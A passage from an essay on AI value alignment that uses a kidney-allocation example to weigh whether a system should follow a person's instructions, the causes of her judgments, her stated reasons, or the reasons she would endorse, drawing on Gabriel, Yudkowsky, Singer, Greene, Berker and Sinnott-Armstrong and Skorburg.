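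*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six things that a system could follow, mostly for the case of one person with one system. The list applies fairly easily to the respondent, though Gabriel did not write about kidneys. The objections in the table are his.

| What the system follows | The patient it would choose | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Her instructions | D, if she has told it to prefer parents | It may take her too literally, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold |
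| Her intentions | D, but it would understand that she meant parents whose children still need them | Intentions can be irrational, misinformed or unethical |
| Her revealed preferences | C | People choose things that harm them or restrict others, and some have learned to expect too little |
| Her informed preferences | Probably E | A rational and informed person can still want terrible things |
| Her interests | None, since her own well-being is not at stake | What is good for one person can wrong another |
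| Her values, or her society's | It depends on the values | Someone has to select them |

Gabriel favours values, and *Position* (2024), a paper on how people and AI systems adapt to each other, also makes human values the main goal of alignment. But Gabriel accepts that a system would in practice follow somebody's *beliefs* about value, and the respondent's beliefs vary with when and how we ask her. Klingefjord and colleagues find his definition of values too vague to use. They define values as the criteria people use in choosing, except those that matter only as a means to something else. On this definition, youth is not one of the respondent's values if she uses it only as a rough sign of how many years a patient would gain, but it is if she thinks young people have had too little of life, even if she would disown that value by the evening. So saying that a system should infer values doesn't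 settle whether it should infer what moves her or what she would endorse.

### What moves her

The causes of the respondent's verdicts are the best guide to what she will do next. Suppose she picks the youngest patient 85% of the time in cases like this one. A system that has learned this will predict her choice correctly 85% of the time, while one that accepts her explanation will expect her to pick D and be right at most 15% of the time. Gabriel also credits revealed preferences with some practical advantages: the data are accessible, economists have studied the approach thoroughly, and a system can react to events without waiting for instructions.

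A respondent's judgments may have causes she would not defend. If she unknowingly marks down patients with foreign-sounding surnames, a system that copies the causes of her judgments will do the same in every hospital that installs it. Gabriel sees no clear reason why people's choices should have authority over what a machine does. He points out, for example, that people adapt to hardship. A patient who has been poor and ill for years may ask for little because she expects little, and a system that learned from her requests would keep giving her little. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a consensus is emerging that revealed preferences are not enough for value alignment, although developers still rely heavily on what people's choices and clicks suggest they want.

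A defender could answer, with Railton, that intuitions sometimes respond to good reasons that nobody has put into words. The respondent's sympathy for C may reflect that a 30-year-old has had fifteen fewer years of life than a 45-year-old. The principle she reaches in the afternoon leaves out this serious consideration, and the system would lose it if it discarded everything she couldn't articulate. But the defence doesn't help the system distinguish her sympathy for the young from her aversion to certain surnames, since both predict her verdicts.

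### Taking her word for it

A system that follows the respondent's stated reason at least treats her as someone who can speak for herself. When she says that dependents matter, she makes a claim that D's family would understand and that C's family, or anyone else, could question. Some recent work on chatbots takes this approach, including the constitution that Bell and colleagues derived in 2026 from annotators' written explanations.

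But she may have made up the reason on the spot, as people did in the choice blindness experiments. If she thought of dependents only because an interviewer was waiting for an answer, a system that gives the kidney to D would be letting mild social pressure determine who gets it.

People can honestly ask for something other than what they want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so handing him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his *decision*, and says his *volition* is for box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. The respondent would be like Fred if she asked for the kidney to go to D because she thought D's children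 had nobody else, when they have another parent at home.

A respondent's stated reasons are easier to defend as recommendations about what should count than as reports of what caused her judgment. She has a better claim to say what she thinks should count than a program has to guess it. Yudkowsky wants a superintelligent system to look beyond what people say, but he doesn't recommend this to human helpers. He thinks they should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of interfering in each other's lives. He also thinks they should defer to a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees.

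Today's AI systems are also unreliable at guessing what someone would want on reflection, which is a good reason to give the respondent a veto. A system that plans to choose E on her behalf should tell her, and stop if she objects. It is harder to justify choosing D on the basis of something she said before hearing about E's eighteen years.

### What she would stand by

Inferring endorsed reasons is attractive because it leaves the respondent with authority over her own values without treating her every mistake as something she values. Yudkowsky defends the most ambitious version, in which a system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals, and had developed in these ways together. The system would then act on the wishes that agreed.

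One of Yudkowsky's examples separates causes, stated reasons and endorsed reasons, much as the example of the three patients does. Fred decides to murder Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. A system that can inspect Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and that his explanation is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a proper reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

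The system follows what Fred would endorse, but it has to identify his hatred to work out what he would endorse. If it accepted his explanation, it would ask whether he endorses stopping a dangerous man, and he might well say yes.

However, what people endorse can depend on how they are guided through reflection, including the order of the cases and the interviewer's leanings. Learning more may also change what a person cares about. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical game turns out. If the hunter-gatherer learned everything the computer scientist knows, he might lose interest in becoming chief, but it would be odd to tell him now that he doesn't really want it.

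Yudkowsky has a partial answer, which is to measure such problems and let the system do less when they are severe. He proposes three rough measures:

- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. If the respondent agrees as soon as someone mentions E's eighteen years, the distance is short. If she would need a long course in ethics first, it is greater.
- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. If the principle she endorses depends on which cases she happens to see first, the spread is large.
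- *Muddle* is how far her wishes contradict each other. She would be muddled if she would bitterly regret passing over C, and would regret passing over E just as much.

The system should also be quicker to act on a predicted "no" than on a predicted "yes". If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the system should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. A system might predict how twenty different afternoons of reflection would end for the respondent. If eighteen ended with a principle that favours E, it could reasonably act on that principle, but if only eleven did, it should ask her.

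This handles accidental effects of order fairly well, but not an influence present every afternoon, such as an interviewer who always favours years gained. It also assumes that the system can predict reflection at all. Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that might have a complete readout of someone's brain. But if a program had only a few hundred verdicts and an interview, its predictions would mostly be guesses, and the respondent can't easily correct guesses about afternoons she never had.

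A person can also stably endorse bad principles, as Cohen's mafioso does. In *The artificial moral advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu propose a system that is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent but takes account of the user's own principles. Such a system could point out that the respondent is about to choose C against her own principle. It is less clear how it could help someone whose principles are cruel.

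### What actually favours a patient

When the respondent judges that a patient should get the kidney, she is trying to be right about the patients. If she learned that her principle was mistaken, she would presumably want to drop it, and would not want a system to keep applying it. This is a strong argument for inferring justifying reasons. Gabriel similarly argues that what people do and believe can be mistaken, so a system can't become ethical just by learning from their existing choices. Its designers still have to decide whose behaviour it should learn from, and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical.

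But then someone has to say what the justifying reasons are. A person who wants to add as many years of life as possible will choose E. A person who thinks everyone deserves a fair share of life may choose C, and one who gives most weight to families may choose D. Someone who objects to ranking patients will draw lots. If the designers build in their own answer, they impose it on patients who may reasonably reject it. Gabriel warns that encoding a single morality in a powerful technology could become a form of domination. Even if the designers had found the true moral theory, they could not expect to persuade everyone.

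Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people could fairly agree on despite disagreeing about morality in general. Human rights are a promising source, because people support them for different reasons, both religious and secular. However, the most widely accepted rights forbid certain acts and give little guidance on priorities. They would forbid the hospital to take a kidney by force, but would not help it choose between C, D and E. Published codes of AI ethics have a similar weakness. Gabriel cites an analysis of 84 documents that found convergence on five principles, including justice and fairness, but substantial disagreement about what the principles mean. Supporters of each patient could therefore say that theirs is the fair choice.

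*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that the standards an AI system should follow depend on its role. A system that does one job should follow the standards appropriate to that job, and a general assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant, not simply the user's preferences. The paper claims that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. People who compare chatbot replies for a developer usually apply a standard such as harmlessness rather than choose the reply they would personally enjoy, so their preferences are evidence about that standard.

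We could treat the respondent's verdicts in the same way, as evidence about how someone who allocates organs ought to choose. This makes the designers' task smaller, since they need only standards for allocating organs, not a complete moral theory. But people who disagree about C, D and E disagree about those standards.

### Debunking arguments

In philosophy, a debunking argument concludes that a judgment has lost its support because of what caused it. It would be convenient if we could use such arguments to discard verdicts with disreputable causes and so avoid choosing a moral theory.

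Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, challenges the common judgments that it is right to divert a runaway trolley but wrong to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains as they judged such cases, and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the harm was close and physical. Singer adds an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors lived in small groups where violence meant hitting, pushing or strangling, so humans evolved an immediate aversion to these acts but not to killing someone by flipping a switch. Singer sees no moral importance in whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago, so he concludes that there is no point in looking for a principle that justifies the different judgments.

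Singer also uses this explanation to attack reflective equilibrium. A scientific theory has to account for the data, but a moral theory is supposed to tell us what to do, and Singer thinks the best one might reject all our ordinary moral judgments. If he is right, an AI system that fits principles to people's verdicts may describe those people well without learning anything about who should get the kidney. He does not object to a wide reflective equilibrium in which people could give up every ordinary moral belief, but he thinks it would no longer be a distinctive method.

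In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, Greene (2014) argues that moral psychology supports certain forms of consequentialism, theories on which the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. Blumenthal-Barby, in *Cognitive (neuro)science and bioethics*, summarises two of his claims: that learning how our judgments work should make us less confident in some of them, and that it can reveal where we rely on intuition but ought to reason more deliberately. Greene applies the second claim to unfamiliar problems. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, criticises his notion of unfamiliarity.

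The kidney case shows that whether a problem is unfamiliar can depend on how we describe it. Organ transplants are very recent, so Greene's argument seems to support the respondent's considered choice of E over her quick choice of C. But her problem is also one of sharing out scarce goods, which people have always had to do.

### Which premise does the moral work

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, sets out what he considers the best argument available to Greene and Singer. It concerns "deontological" intuitions, such as the intuition that pushing the stranger is wrong even though it would save more lives. In outline:

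1. The emotional process behind deontological intuitions responds to how personal a harm is.
2. How personal a harm is makes no moral difference.
3. So this process responds to something that makes no moral difference.
4. So deontological intuitions carry no weight, while consequentialist ones still do.

Berker points out that deleting the word "emotional" would not weaken the argument, so the brain scans contribute nothing to it. The argument's moral conclusion depends on its second premise, which brain scans cannot establish.

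He also doubts the first premise. In an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm, a trolley threatens five people sitting on a giant turntable. Someone can push the turntable to swing them out of the way, but the turntable will crush a bystander. This harm is personal by the criteria Greene's team used, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible to cause it. So people who refuse to push the stranger may be responding to something other than how personal the harm is, which may seem to matter a great deal once we identify it.

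The last step also has a problem, because opponents of consequentialism can make the same kind of argument. They can say that consequentialist intuitions ignore something important, such as the fact that one person's gain doesn't make up for another person's loss. Similarly, a supporter of patient C could object that the respondent's endorsed principle counts total years and ignores how much life each patient has already had.

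Berker also rejects several quick arguments for dismissing an intuition. The fact that an intuition is emotional doesn't show that it is unreliable, because emotions may help people notice what matters. We can't dismiss it as a crude rule of thumb unless we already know the right answers it misses. Its evolutionary origin doesn't discredit it either, since evolution presumably also produced the intuitions that consequentialists rely on.

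The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Singer himself says that Greene's data cannot prove any moral view, and that a normative argument has to connect the data to one. According to Roskies (2018), all parties agree that neuroscience does not lead directly to an ethical conclusion. Greene relies on the premise that certain factors are morally irrelevant. He finds this premise self-evident, but others dispute it.

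### Causes as a filter

Berker allows neuroscience an indirect role. Brain scans might help researchers find the features people respond to, just as a friend might help someone stuck on a mathematical proof by suggesting a theorem, but neither the scan nor the friend is part of the justification. This seems right about brain scans, but a debunking argument still needs some evidence about causes, because it relies on a true premise about which features affect a verdict. Experiments that vary one feature of a patient at a time can support that premise directly.

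Suppose two members of a hospital committee both choose E. The first does so because of the eighteen years, and the second because E is white and the other patients are not. Both say they chose E for the years, and the second may sincerely believe it. A system trying to infer endorsed or justifying reasons should learn from the first verdict and ignore the second, but it can't do this without evidence about what caused each verdict. So it may need to learn about causes to filter verdicts, even if causes are not what it ultimately wants to infer.

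The system also needs a moral premise, here that race should not affect who gets a kidney. Hardly anyone on a hospital committee would openly dispute that, so the hard part is finding out whether race did affect the verdict. For the respondent who chose C, we have assumed the system knows that youth influenced her, and the hard part is that people disagree about whether youth should count. The debunking argument does not prove the verdict wrong in either case, since people can reach a correct verdict for a bad reason.

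Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose getting the moral premises from people themselves. They ask members of the public which features of a patient should or should not influence who gets a kidney. In their preliminary surveys, the vast majority rejected race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth and reliance on government assistance. Almost everyone accepted urgency, waiting time, chance of success, age, health and life expectancy. People were divided about whether having dependents should count.

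By this standard, the respondent's stated reason is more controversial than youth, the actual cause of her judgment. But Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg wonder whether people care about age only because it usually indicates life expectancy, and suggest varying age and life expectancy separately. Comparing C and E would be a good test, since C is younger but would gain fewer years.

Participants then choose between patients in cases where the accepted features conflict, and can toss a coin if they see no significant difference. A program learns a model of each person's choices. The researchers would then correct the model for three kinds of error:

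- *Ignorance.* They give people different amounts of information and measure how their verdicts change. The idea comes from the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.
- *Confusion.* They vary whether patients differ in three, six or nine features. If a participant gives great weight to one feature only when there are nine, the others may have confused her. She may also think that the feature matters more in that context, and the researchers admit that this would be hard to rule out.
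- *Bias.* They leave out the features that people rejected. A patient's postcode can still stand in for race, so they also compare how often black and white patients get the kidney when everything else is equal.

Comparing how the system treats black and white patients requires data on race, although the system must not use race to choose between them. Suppose researchers give the system 1,000 pairs of equally good candidates, each with one black and one white patient, and it picks the white patient in 560 pairs. That is far more than chance would explain, but the researchers could not detect the disparity without knowing each patient's race.

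Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg don't think such corrections impose an outside standard, because people already criticise each other's judgments for being ignorant, confused or biased. This argument is persuasive when the respondent would be embarrassed to learn what had influenced her judgment. It doesn't help if she and her neighbours share a prejudice and approve of it. If most people in a town thought that the rich should come first, the system would count wealth as relevant, and its check for bias would not correct this. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that no survey can establish which features should matter. They hope to predict what informed, rational and impartial people would say, and to treat this as evidence of what is right. The reasons they want the system to infer therefore fall somewhere between endorsed and justifying reasons.

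### Predicting, acting, auditing and making policy

The best target depends partly on the system's purpose. Suppose the respondent joins the hospital's transplant committee, and its chair wants to know how she will vote tomorrow. The system should predict C, using everything that affects her vote, including influences nobody would defend, such as how tired she is or whose file is on top. If the chair wants to know what she will *say* in the meeting, her stated reason is a better guide, and the system should predict that she will talk about children.

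Now suppose she is on holiday and has asked the system to vote for her. The system would be a poor substitute if it copied a quick reaction she would disown, or held her to an explanation she gave under pressure. E is the best guess, provided her endorsement is stable and she would readily agree if someone explained the choice to her. If the system can reach her, it should ask. Researchers have not settled on this answer. As recently as 2026, Cousins and colleagues left open whether a system should follow a person's actual decision process or an idealised one.

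When the person is present but in no state to judge well, the system can advise without deciding. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get a kidney. They would give such a surgeon a program trained on his own choices in hundreds of cases and corrected for ignorance, confusion and bias. If its choice matched his, he could be more confident, and if not, he would have a reason to think again or call a colleague. A similar program could tell the respondent that she usually picks the youngest patient, but on reflection would probably want the kidney to go where it adds the most years of life.

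An audit of her bias has to identify both what moves her and the standard to compare it with. Suppose she judges 200 cases in which the youngest patient is not the one who would gain the most years, and she picks the youngest in 150 of them. The auditor needs to know that youth moves her to find the pattern, and that she endorses saving the most years to call it a bias. Even with both, the auditor can't tell her which one to change. She may decide that her verdicts are mistaken, or that her principle is too crude because it ignores how long people have already lived. The hospital may also want to audit her against its own rules, whether or not she agrees with them.

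Public policy is different because the respondent's authority over her own values does not give her authority over who gets a kidney. C, D and E could each object to letting an afternoon of her thinking settle that. A policy also has to answer objections she may not have considered, such as that her principle is unfair to some disabled patients. The hospital owes its patients justifying reasons. Since people disagree about what those are, it also needs a procedure that the patients could accept as fair, as Gabriel argues.

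What people endorse can still contribute to that procedure. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would combine the corrected models of many individuals into a model of the group, partly because the public pays for public hospitals and has some right to see its values represented. They call this "artificial improved democracy" and admit that it is unclear how best to combine the models. Yudkowsky would also consider how strong and clear people's wishes are, since he thinks a strong and clear wish of 10% of people might offset a weak and muddled preference of 60%. Where people's extrapolated wishes conflict, his system would mostly not act. That is sensible for decisions about the future of humanity, which can often wait, but a donated kidney remains usable for only a short time. If the hospital waits for people to agree about C, D and E, nobody will get the kidney.

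Hospitals could also go from predicting decisions with a system to making decisions with it, without noticing the change. The transplant centre might buy a system to predict its committee's votes, find that it is right 85% of the time, and start letting it choose at night when the committee can't meet. If the other members are like the respondent, the system will give the kidney to C because youth influences their votes, although none of them decided that youth should count.
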